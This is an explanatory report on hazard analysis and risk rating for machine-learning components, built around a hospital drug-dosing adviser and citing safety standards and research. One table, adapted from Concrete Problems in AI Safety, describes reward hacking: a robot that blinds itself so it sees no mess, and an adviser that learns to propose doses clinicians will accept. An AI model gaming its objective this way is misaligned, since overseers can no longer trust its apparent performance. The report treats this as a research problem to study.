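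A monitor is much easier to build for some components than for others. In the argument pattern that Smith and colleagues give for the expected and accurate mode, one branch claims that each output is either harmless or masked once it crosses its safety threshold. This branch includes the assumption that the system can detect the crossing. It often can for an overdose, because the limit applies to the dose itself and a simple program can compare the two. In the narrow lane, the limit applies to the *error* in the estimate. A monitor would need to know the true distance to the line, and a car with another reliable way to measure that distance might not need the learned component.

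The scheme has other limits, some of which Smith and colleagues state. They do not claim their account of the modes is complete, and they leave out interactions between the learned component and other components. They illustrate the modes with examples but do not report a trial of analysts using them on a real system. The modes also cover the value of an output but not its timing. A correct dose that appears an hour late fits none of them very well, so the team still needs guide words such as "late" and "omission". Kurd, Kelly and Austin included missing outputs and excessive response times among their failure modes.

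It therefore makes sense to use hazard contribution modes alongside other methods. Smith and colleagues likewise expected analysts to combine them with failure modes and effects analysis. The dosing team could complete its SHARD table first, then ask, for each deviation in a recommended value, whether an accurate output could have the same effect.

### Later use

It is not clear how many developers use the scheme. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, recommended it as a way to think about the safety of systems in operation, but asked how far industry was practising such measures. Smith and colleagues planned to add templates and guided selection of argument patterns to AdvoCATE, their software for writing assurance cases, but had published only one of their four patterns in full. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific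 Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) cites their paper, so researchers who study such patterns at least know of it.

Other researchers, such as Qi and colleagues with their "latent hazards", have studied the causes behind the outputs. Classifying a component's outputs identifies the danger it contributes to, and finding the cause complements this by showing the developer what to correct.

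HSE, which published Lisboa's review, is now considering how to assess the risks of AI in industry. In slides that do not necessarily reflect HSE policy, Chambers (2025) proposes adapting four established methods. Two are HAZOP and a version of failure modes and effects analysis that also rates how critical each failure is. The others are fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and layer of protection analysis, which examines whether the safeguards are sufficient. Industrial safety engineers already know these methods, which should make them easier to adopt. However, failure mode analysis leaves out outputs that are accurate but still dangerous, so analysts would have to check for those separately.

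## Checklists of causes in data, training and deployment

Hazard contribution modes describe how the learned adviser's output can endanger a patient, but not why the model produces that output. The cause often lies earlier in development, in how the data were chosen, labelled and split into training and test sets, or in the choice of model type. Researchers and standards bodies have compiled checklists of weaknesses that can enter at these stages. This report classes most of the items as causes, although some of the lists call them hazards.

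### Working through a checklist

After identifying the hazards, a team works through a cause checklist one stage of the system's life at a time, asking which hazard each listed weakness could cause. If a weakness could plausibly cause a hazard, the team records it in the hazard log as a cause of that hazard. Otherwise, it records why it excluded the item.

Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, describe a similar procedure for a list of 24 weaknesses. At each stage, the team drops the items that cannot arise there. Domain experts and data scientists then drop those that do not matter for the application, and give a written reason for every decision. For the learned dosing adviser, part of the result might look like this:

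| Stage | Listed weakness | Link to a hazard, or reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Inadequate specification of the operating context | Overdose: nobody has said whether the adviser covers patients on dialysis |
| Data collection and preparation | Insufficient data representation | Overdose: few past patients had poor kidney function |
| Data collection and preparation | Problems of synthetic data | Excluded because the team uses only real prescriptions; reconsider if the supplier adds simulated patients |
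| Modelling | Lack of robustness | Overdose: a tiny change in the kidney result causes a large jump in the dose |
| Evaluation and deployment | Operational data issues | Interaction: the live record system keeps home medicines in a field that the model does not read |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Concept drift | Undertreatment: bacteria become resistant, so last year's dose no longer works |

Concept drift means that the right answer for the same input has changed. Data drift, a separate item on the list, means that the inputs have changed, for example because a hospital ward now admits older patients.

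Schnitzer and colleagues also sort the items by how a team can deal with them. Developers can measure technical weaknesses, such as a model that fits its training data too closely. Socio-technical weaknesses, such as discrimination, require human judgement about what to measure. For procedural weaknesses, such as a poor choice of model, a second person reviews the developer's written reasons. Another label shows whether the developer can act alone or needs help from people who know the application. These labels help a manager assign work but do not indicate how dangerous a weakness is.

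The researchers tried the procedure on a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault that can start wildfires. They excluded discriminatory bias because the network's only inputs were voltage and current. They kept data drift because temperature and humidity affect the measurements and vary between locations. They simulated the procedure by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours. They describe the results for only four of the 24 items.

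### From a cleaning robot to perception systems

An influential early list came from AI researchers who were setting out a research agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that could lead to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from mistakes in the design of a machine-learning system. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

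| Problem | Cleaning robot | Possible equivalent in a dosing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Its training rewards curing the infection and ignores damage to the kidneys |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Its training rewards doses that clinicians confirm, so it learns what they will accept |
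| Scalable oversight | It can seldom ask people whether they want to keep an object | Pharmacists can check only one training recommendation in 500 |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | It tries unusual doses on real patients to see what happens |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor | It learns from adults and then advises on a 14-year-old |

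Amodei and colleagues grouped the problems by where the process goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the objective is right but impractical to check often. The other two, unsafe exploration and distributional shift, arise during learning, even with the right objective. A team whose model learns only from past prescriptions could rule out unsafe exploration, because the model never experiments.

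The list by Amodei and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues took a wider view of safety, including monitoring and systemic effects. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations usually have relatively limited potential for harm. This is less reassuring for a system that recommends doses, because clinicians may stop checking its recommendations.

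Engineers at Bosch drew up a more technical list for neural networks that interpret camera images and other sensor data in vehicles. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, named nine "safety concerns". Three years later, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expanded them to fourteen and sorted them into four groups by source:

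- **Open-world context:** for example, nobody can specify every condition on the road, and the conditions change over time.
- **Data and data set preparation:** for example, labels are wrong, or the developers recorded the data with a different camera from the one in the car.
- **Characteristics of the network:** for example, it is overconfident, or a small change to an image changes its answer.
- **Analysis and evaluation:** for example, the score counts a distant pedestrian as heavily as one directly in front of the car.

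Some of the concerns that Willers and colleagues include can make the network give a wrong answer, while others make it hard to judge whether the network is safe. For example, if the dosing team puts a patient's Monday prescription in the training data and the almost identical Tuesday one in the test data, the model's test score will be too high. This leak does not cause overdoses, but it can keep the test from revealing them. The team should therefore record the leak against the test result it undermines, since it would look irrelevant if the team only asked which hazard it causes.

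### Burton's causal model

A checklist item is several steps away from any harm, and Simon Burton sets out these steps in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. A *cause*, such as a gap in the training data, produces an *insufficiency*, a lasting weakness in the model. The insufficiency leads to an *error* only when the model receives a certain kind of input, the *triggering condition*. The error can become a safety-related failure unless later processing compensates for it.

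Burton includes two of the 2016 problems, scalable oversight and distributional shift, among his causes. His example analysis of a pedestrian detector is a table that lists the insufficiency and cause behind each type of error, with measures to take during design and operation. Some cells are empty. For example, the table lists no design measure for cases where distributional shift causes the detector to report pedestrians who are not there, so the developers have to rely on recognising unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving. An empty cell shows a reviewer where the safety case depends on a single type of protection.

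Burton defines acceptable behaviour with a contract under which the output must meet certain guarantees whenever the input meets certain assumptions. For the dosing adviser, the assumption might be that the record contains today's kidney result, and the guarantee might be that the dose is within the limit for that result. The developers can't test every possible patient, so they set a minimum probability that the guarantee will hold and collect evidence that the model achieves it.

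### Following one cause to an overdose

The rarity of patients with poor kidney function in the training data can serve as an example. Each step towards an overdose is a separate claim that the dosing team can test:

| Step | Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Patients with poor kidney function are rare in the training data | Count them and compare their share with that on the wards |
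| Insufficiency | Because of this, the model has not learned to reduce their doses enough | Train two copies of the model that differ only in how many such patients they learn from, and compare the doses |
| Triggering condition | Patients with poor kidney function are prescribed the drug | Count such prescriptions in the ward's records |
| Error | The adviser recommends too much for them | Test it on a separate set of these patients, using the manufacturer's limits |
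| No compensation | Neither the table of maximum doses nor the clinician stops the dose | Run the wrong doses through the table, and plant some among the recommendations that clinicians review |
| Hazard | A patient is about to receive an overdose | Have a pharmacist check every confirmed order during a supervised trial |

The comparison of two copies adapts a test that *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposed for a network that finds the track ahead of a driverless train. The test trains one copy on accurate labels and another on deliberately inaccurate ones, with everything else the same, to measure how much wrong labels harm the network. In the hospital, both copies might recommend too high a dose, possibly because clinicians used to overdose these patients. In that case, adding more of the same prescriptions would reinforce the mistake.

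For the error step, the team needs a separate set of patients because an overall score can hide the problem. Suppose that 2 percent of the ward's patients have poor kidney function. The adviser recommends too much for 30 percent of them, but for only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The overall failure rate is then:

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

The adviser would meet a target of 99 percent acceptable doses while endangering almost a third of the patients with poor kidney function. If these patients made up only 0.5 percent of the test set, the measured failure rate would fall to about 0.25 percent. Burton warns that any measured rate depends on how well the test inputs reflect real use, and recommends checking how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Willers and colleagues add that extra rare cases in the general test set can distort the estimate of ordinary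 performance. The team should therefore report results for the rare cases and for the general test set separately.

The table of maximum doses does not help if it lists only one maximum per drug for all adults, because a full dose then passes even when the patient's kidneys barely work. Burton calls the proportion of errors that a safeguard detects its *diagnostic coverage*. If the table catches none of these errors and clinicians catch 80 percent, about 6 in every 100 patients with poor kidneys would still be about to receive an overdose.

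The team could add more of these patients to the training data, add kidney function to the table of maximum doses, or both. Whichever it chooses, it has to repeat the later tests. Abrecht and colleagues point out that adding data for rare cases may affect performance on others, so the new model might start to underdose patients with healthy kidneys.

Burton divides the evidence into four categories: direct measurements of failure, tests of particular weaknesses in the model, measures during operation, and measures during design. He argues that a convincing case normally needs a combination of these, since each category helps support the assumptions behind the others.

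### ISO 21448, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800

Much of this vocabulary comes from the car industry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers vehicles that are dangerous because their specification or performance is inadequate, even though nothing has broken. Abrecht and colleagues use its causal chain, in which an insufficiency and a triggering condition lead to hazardous behaviour. They also explain that developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and keep looking for new risks once the vehicles are on the road.

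ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers more than vehicles. It describes properties, risk factors, methods and processes for three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to the IET, a follow-on specification, TS 22440, is meant to turn that guidance into preliminary requirements.

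ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the most useful of the three for connecting causes to hazards, because developers who follow it have to justify each detailed safety requirement for the AI. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, explains that a requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as a safety requirement from the vehicle analysis, or to a possible root cause or trigger of the AI's weaknesses. Developers must also justify how the requirement helps to meet the vehicle's safety requirements or control those weaknesses.

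Hawkins gives the example of a system that detects stop signs. The vehicle analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider braking distance and the number of images the car needs to make a decision, and derive a requirement that the AI detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95 percent of the images taken within 80 metres of it. A later requirement about the training data can refer to that figure.

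All three documents are in their first edition, but work on revisions or successors is under way:

| Document | Type | Published | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard | June 2022 | A working draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | January 2024 | TS 22440, a separate specification in several parts, is in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | December 2024 | Marked for revision in February 2026 |

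ISO 21448 replaced a preliminary version from 2019, which ISO has withdrawn but some of the papers on safety concerns still cite. ISO began revising ISO 21448 in October 2025 and listed the new text as a working draft on 3 July 2026. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of TS 22440 Part 3, which contains examples. In February 2026, ISO gave ISO/PAS 8800 the status code for documents that need revision. A safety case that cites any of these documents should therefore state the edition.

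### When causes take the place of hazards

*Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, a set of slides for safety engineers by Wiggins and Hume, lists four "Hazards of AI": variability, drift, interpretability and accuracy. None of these is a state in which a patient, driver or worker is in danger. Variability and drift are possible causes of such a state. Interpretability and accuracy are properties that engineers want, so presumably the problem is a lack of them.

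Suppose the dosing team copied these four items into its hazard log and built the safety case around them. It could close every one:

| Listed "hazard" | Evidence for closing it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Variability | The same patient details produce the same dose 1,000 times in a row | The adviser recommends the same overdose every time |
| Drift | The recommendations for a fixed set of patients have not changed in a year | The doses for patients with poor kidneys have been too high since the first day |
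| Interpretability | The screen shows which factors influenced the dose | The clinician reads a plausible explanation of a wrong dose |
| Accuracy | 99.3 percent of doses are within the limits | Most of the other 0.7 percent go to patients with poor kidneys |

Each piece of evidence may be sound, and the log would have no open items, but the safety case would contain no argument that overdoses are acceptably unlikely. It would not mention allergies, because an adviser that ignores them can still be consistent, stable, easy to interpret and accurate by its own measure.

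Elsewhere in the slides, Wiggins and Hume go beyond these four items and tell engineers to understand how people will use the system, identify the hazards, decide what risk is tolerable and return to the assessment later. The mistake is in the heading, but a busy team could easily copy the list and leave out the rest.

Schnitzer and colleagues used similar wording in 2023, when they called their 24 root causes "AI hazards". In 2024 they adopted the term "safety concerns" and proposed supporting a safety case by showing that these are absent. They break each concern down into requirements that are either met or not met. For example, a certain number of independent experts must have approved the model's design. A team building a dosing system could meet that requirement without anyone asking which patients might receive the wrong dose. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing the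 concerns doesn't provide an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, and they regard their method as one part of a larger safety case.

A team that has used a checklist of causes as its hazard list can keep most of its work. It should write a separate list of hazards, then add a column to the checklist linking each cause to a hazard or to the evidence it could undermine. Any hazard with no linked causes needs more analysis.

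### What the checklists add

Supporters of cause checklists can reply that whole-system analysis often stops too early. The dosing team might trace an overdose to "the model recommends too much" and stop there. Abrecht and colleagues argue that dealing with wrong outputs directly is not enough, because very different conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. An excessive dose could result from too few patients with poor kidneys in the training data, from past overdoses labelled as correct, or from a laboratory's change of units. More data would help with the first problem but not the other two.

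Nurses and pharmacists know a great deal about how doses go wrong, but they would probably also miss some of the listed weaknesses, such as the same patient appearing in both the training and the test data. The IET suggests checking AI components for typical problems such as distribution shift and model uncertainty, and inviting a data scientist to the hazard analysis. A checklist gives the data scientist a starting point. Abrecht and colleagues add that developers can reuse a list of concerns across projects, but usually need to adapt the remedies to each system.

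This is a good reason to use a checklist after the system-level analysis, but it does not make its items hazards. There is little evidence of how many additional causes the lists find in practice. Besides the power-grid interviews, Schnitzer and colleagues illustrated their 2024 method with three concerns for one component of the driverless train.

The lists also reflect the systems they were written for. Abrecht and colleagues limit theirs to perception tasks without a feedback loop, which makes sense for a camera, because recognising a stop sign does not change the sign. But a dosing adviser can influence its own future training data. If clinicians confirm its excessive doses and the hospital retrains the model on those prescriptions, the mistakes enter the training data as examples of correct practice. The dosing team would have to add this cause to the checklist.

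## Rating hazards by severity and likelihood

The dosing team has identified four hazards with many causes, and it can't address them all at once. Rating the hazards helps the team decide which ones it must remove or reduce before anyone uses the adviser, how strong the evidence about each must be, and when the hospital can accept the remaining risk. Most teams rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. For a learned component, likelihood is usually much harder to judge than severity.

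### The risk matrix

A risk matrix has severity along one side and likelihood along the other, with a score in each cell. It rates hazards one by one, unlike Fox and Thomson's four levels, which apply to whole applications. The NHS publishes this example on its standards website:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
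| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Major" includes the death of one patient, and "catastrophic" includes the deaths of several. "Medium" likelihood means "possible". So if the team considers it possible that an overdose could kill a patient, the hazard scores 3.

A single software error can harm many patients. A doctor who misplaces a decimal point endangers one patient, but a wrong kidney threshold in the adviser affects every patient whose kidney function it misclassifies until somebody notices. If several could die before then, overdose is catastrophic and scores 4.

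The hospital must also decide what each score requires. A 4 or 5 might prevent release, a 3 might be acceptable only if further risk reduction is impractical, and a 1 or 2 might need only monitoring. The team then adds controls and rates the hazard again. Suppose it adds kidney function to the table of maximum doses, which lowers the likelihood of a single fatal overdose from medium to low. The score stays at 3, even if the new table would prevent nine overdoses in ten. A slightly more optimistic team might choose "very low" and get a 2. The hazard log should therefore give the reasons for each rating as well as the score.

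Likelihood also needs a unit. If one recommendation in 10,000 leads to a dangerous dose, the likelihood per recommendation looks very low. But a hospital that makes 50,000 recommendations a year should expect about five such doses, so the likelihood per year is very high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* avoids this confusion by stating the unit in an example likelihood band, which runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year on one site.

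### DCB0129 and DCB0160

Under these two standards, the manufacturer and the hospital must each assess the risks. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to manage clinical risks proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS guidance, the hospital has a right to see the manufacturer's safety case report, which includes the controls built into the product and any that the manufacturer has transferred to the hospital.

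A rating can be misleading if it depends on controls transferred to another organisation. For example, a manufacturer might rate overdose as unlikely because a clinician will check every dose. If the ward has no time for these checks, the hospital can't rely on that rating.

*A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* (Despotou, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) applies the earlier versions of these standards to an emergency department. It describes three controls on prescribing errors: guidance for the prescriber, an electronic alert and a review by another clinician. An error becomes a hazard only if all three fail. The same review also controls another failure in the analysis, so a team that overestimates how well one control works may underrate several risks.

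The consultation on the two standards has closed, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises them. Until then, the 2018 versions apply, which are version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160. Since February 2026, the law has allowed such standards to bind IT suppliers, so a revised DCB0129 could become compulsory for manufacturers.

NHS England also held 11 focus groups in 2025. Participants widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products, similar to the classes used for medical devices. If NHS England adopts this idea, a product's rating will help determine which rules its manufacturer must follow.

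### Integrity levels and acceptable risk

An integrity level sets a reliability target for a safety function, based on the hazard's rating. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail fewer than one in 10 times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one failure in 10,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Higher levels also require more rigorous development.

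*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets the target for a learned component by using fault tree analysis to divide a whole-system target among the components. In the dosing system, an overdose gets through if the adviser recommends it and the clinician misses it. Suppose the adviser makes 50,000 recommendations a year, the hospital will tolerate one dangerous dose a year, and clinicians miss one error in ten. The adviser may then make at most ten dangerous errors a year, or 1 in 5,000 recommendations.

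Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" test, which comes from UK law, a team that has met its target must still keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of going further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes to check a recommendation. Checking all 50,000 would take about 4,200 hours a year, which the hospital might reasonably refuse. Checking only the 2 percent for patients with poor kidney function would take about 83 hours, and the hospital would find it hard to argue that this is impractical.

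The test also needs an upper limit on risk, above which the hospital won't use the adviser. Otherwise, a team could do everything practicable and still release an adviser that kills too many patients.

### What 3,000 error-free cases show

Suppose the team tests the learned adviser on 3,000 cases and finds no dangerous errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error might not appear in the test. If the adviser makes a dangerous error in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

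(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

For any large test without errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation, known as the rule of three. The hospital can use the result to calculate how many dangerous doses might get past its clinicians if they catch 90 percent of the adviser's errors:

50,000 recommendations × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 a year

The true figure may well be zero, but the test can't rule out an average of five dangerous doses a year. At that rate, about one year in eight would have eight or more.

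If the team had found one dangerous error, the bound would be about 0.16 percent, or eight doses a year. After correcting the error, the team would need to test the adviser on new cases to get back to 0.1 percent, because it would have adjusted the adviser to fit the old ones.

Stricter targets soon become impractical to verify. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million error-free cases, or 60 years of the hospital's recommendations.

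The calculation depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What could break it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The cases are independent | The 3,000 cases come from 600 patients with five similar prescriptions each | At worst, there are only 600 useful cases, and up to 25 dangerous doses a year remain possible |
| The cases represent actual use | The cases come from a surgical ward, but the hospital uses the adviser on a ward for elderly patients | The bound may not apply to the new ward |
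| Testers recognise every dangerous error | They compare the doses with past prescriptions, some of which were overdoses | The test may contain errors that nobody counted |
| The adviser stays the same | The supplier retrains it | The new version has no error-free cases of its own |
| Clinicians catch 90 percent of errors | They catch only half of the errors that this adviser makes | Up to 25 dangerous doses a year remain possible |
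| The hospital makes 50,000 recommendations a year | It doubles the number of wards that use the adviser | Up to ten dangerous doses a year remain possible |

### Why learned components make this harder

A worn valve may fail at roughly random times, but a model tends to fail repeatedly on particular kinds of input, especially those that were rare in training. An overall bound, like an overall test score, can hide this pattern even if every assumption in the table holds.

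If 2 percent of the test cases involve patients with poor kidney function, there are only 60 such cases. By the rule of three, 60 error-free cases give an upper bound of 5 percent on the error rate for this group. The hospital makes about 1,000 recommendations a year for these patients, so up to 50 could be dangerous, and five could get past the clinicians. The total is the same as before, but the risk for each of these recommendations could be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. To show an error rate below 0.1 percent, the team would need 3,000 cases from this group, which would take three years to collect.

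The 90 percent figure for clinicians has a similar weakness. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a hard case is likely to cause both a system and its backup to fail. Clinicians may catch almost every dose that is ten times too high but miss many that are 50 percent too high for a patient with failing kidneys. If the adviser mostly makes the second kind of error, the 90 percent figure is too optimistic. The team should therefore test clinicians on the kinds of errors the adviser is likely to make.

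Zhao and colleagues also explain that treating test cases as repeated trials with a constant failure rate requires a frozen system in an unchanging environment. If a supplier retrains the adviser every month, each version makes only about 4,200 recommendations. Even a month without failures would leave an upper bound of about 0.07 percent on the failure rate, and the count would restart with the next version.

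*Conservative Bayesian inference* makes better use of limited testing by combining it with other evidence about how developers built and checked the model. Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. When failures are rare or absent, a distribution chosen for convenience can make the system look safer than it is. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. Error-free use can increase confidence further, but the assessor still has to justify the starting belief, and the published versions mostly assume that neither the system nor its use changes.

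### Weighting errors by how often they matter

Dong and colleagues, who also include Zhao, developed a method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use. This pattern of use is called the *operational profile*.
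3. Try many slightly different inputs within each cell and estimate the proportion that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency in use, and add up the results.

A dosing version with only three large cells shows why the weights matter:

| Kidney function | Dangerous error rate | Share of cases on a general ward | Share of cases on a kidney ward |
|---|---|---|---|
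| Healthy | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
| Reduced | 0.1% | 8% | 30% |
| Poor | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| **Weighted error rate** | | **0.08%** | **1.8%** |

The same model is about 24 times as likely to make a dangerous error on the kidney ward. If the hospital has reliable error rates for each group, it can estimate the effect of such a move in advance.

Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the method on points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The model's ordinary test error is 1.8 percent, while the weighted estimate is 0.489 percent. A simple average over the cells would be lower, at 0.298 percent, because most errors occur near the middle of the square, where inputs are also common.

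The reported 97.5 percent upper bound of 0.490 percent does not follow from the paper's formula and printed variance, which would give about 0.88 percent. The bound does fit if the printed variance is actually a standard deviation, so anyone who wants to reuse the result should check the calculation first.

The method can also change which model looks better. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on images altered to fool it. They used two standard image collections:

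| Images | Training | Test error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the first model does better on the ordinary test, but the second does better on the weighted estimate because it accounts for slightly altered images, which the first model often gets wrong.

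The method rests on seven stated assumptions. One is that the available data represent actual use, although Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect balanced training data on purpose. Another is that the majority of the model's own answers are correct in cells that contain no data. If the dosing adviser consistently overdosed a rare group of patients missing from the data, the method would count those overdoses as correct. This assumption may be one reason some of the estimates are so far below the test error. Dong and colleagues accept that it is strong when a model performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label such cases.

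The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. A HAZOP showed that if the vehicle misclassified an object, it could come too close to the equipment or collide with it. In tests, adversarial training lowered the model's average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, from 0.92 to 0.85. The weighted method nevertheless rated that model as more reliable. On a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the score fell further, from 0.99 to 0.80, and the results suggested that adversarial training could make the robot less reliable.

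The underwater study does not show that the vehicle is safe enough. Dong and colleagues wanted to base the safety target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they warned that there might not be enough data on that performance.

### Absolute targets and human performance

An absolute target sets a fixed limit, such as one dangerous dose a year, while a comparative target requires the new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. French railway law uses comparative targets, and US regulators ask makers of new medical devices to show that each device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many systems with learned components. Researchers have also studied stricter comparative targets for self-driving cars, including one that requires them to be 100 times safer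 than the average human driver.

The choice between a comparative and an absolute target can reverse the decision. Suppose clinicians without the adviser give ten dangerous doses a year, and the hospital has shown that clinicians with it would give no more than five. The adviser passes the comparison, but the hospital has not shown that it meets an absolute target of one dangerous dose a year.

The comparison is attractive because refusing the adviser would leave patients with the existing errors. It also avoids demanding perfection where experts disagree about the right answer. Zhao and colleagues note that no model can eliminate error in such cases. But the hospital has to measure its clinicians' error rate, ideally on the same patients and with the same definition of a dangerous dose. The figure of ten is only a guess if nobody has looked for unreported errors.

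An improvement on average can also make some patients worse off. The adviser might prevent eight of the clinicians' ten errors but add three new ones, all in patients with poor kidney function. The hospital should compare the results for each important group as well, and set an absolute limit that no group may exceed.

### Rating by severity alone

Some engineers prefer to rate hazards by severity alone when nobody can justify a likelihood. A made-up likelihood can move a potentially fatal hazard into an acceptable cell of the matrix, where it may receive little further attention. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a long-running controversy over using probabilities for the safety of conventional software, but they consider probabilities useful for machine learning because its uncertainty is easier to express that way. Developers of general-purpose AI models face a similar problem with rare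 but extreme harms, and some use thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead.

Rating hazards by severity alone often fails to separate them. Overdose, undertreatment, interaction and allergy can all kill a patient, so all four would get the same rating. The overdose rating also wouldn't improve if the team added a control that prevented 99 percent of overdoses, so it can't help the team decide when to stop adding controls.

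A reasonable compromise is to let severity determine how much evidence and how many separate safeguards a hazard needs, and to assume a high likelihood until there is evidence for a lower one. For overdose, the entry in the hazard log might read:

> The severity is catastrophic because one fault could affect several patients. The likelihood is unknown for patients with poor kidney function, since the test included only 60 of them, so the team has provisionally rated it high. These ratings give a score of 5. The adviser must not make recommendations for these patients until the team has tested it on enough of them to justify a lower rating.

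## Turning the hazard list into a safety argument

The dosing team has now listed four hazards, with their ratings, causes and planned controls. A safety case has to connect this list to the conclusion that the adviser is acceptably safe. The usual argument rests on two claims. The *control claim* is that the team has reduced the risk from every listed hazard to an acceptable level. The *adequacy claim* is that the team's search for hazards was good enough that we can trust the list.

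Teams generally know how to support the control claim. For the allergy hazard, the team might show that the adviser never recommended a conflicting drug in 500 test cases, and that clinicians ask patients about allergies missing from the record. A reviewer who doubts this can ask for more tests.

No test can show that a list is complete. The team can only show that it searched in a sensible way, which means giving evidence about its method, its members, its sources and the review of its work:

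| Part of the adequacy claim | Evidence | Doubt a reviewer might raise |
|---|---|---|
| The method suited the system | SHARD tables and STPA diagrams, with a reason for each exclusion | Nobody analysed how the supplier trains the model |
| The team had the right knowledge | Names, roles and attendance at each session | No nurse attended, although nurses give the drugs |
| The team used the available sources | Incident reports and hazard lists from similar products | Incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed |
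| Somebody else looked for gaps | A second group's list, drawn up separately | The second group came from the same department |

A separate review can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, had several reviewers inspect a requirements document independently, then used capture–recapture to estimate how much work remained. The dosing team could do something similar with hazards or their causes. If one reviewer finds eight causes of overdose, another finds six, and four appear on both lists, the simplest version of the technique estimates the total as 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The reviewers have found ten different causes between them, so about two remain to be found. The estimate will be too low if some causes are hard for everyone to spot, because the reviewers' lists will overlap on the easy ones and both omit the hard ones.

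The claim that the hazard list is adequate is often the weakest part of a safety case. The evidence for it is indirect, since a good method and an experienced team can still miss a hazard. It is also easy to assume the claim without supporting it, as in the GSN standard's example. Developers of a learned component may have little choice but to do so, because somebody else analysed the hazards of the wider system.

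### AMLAS

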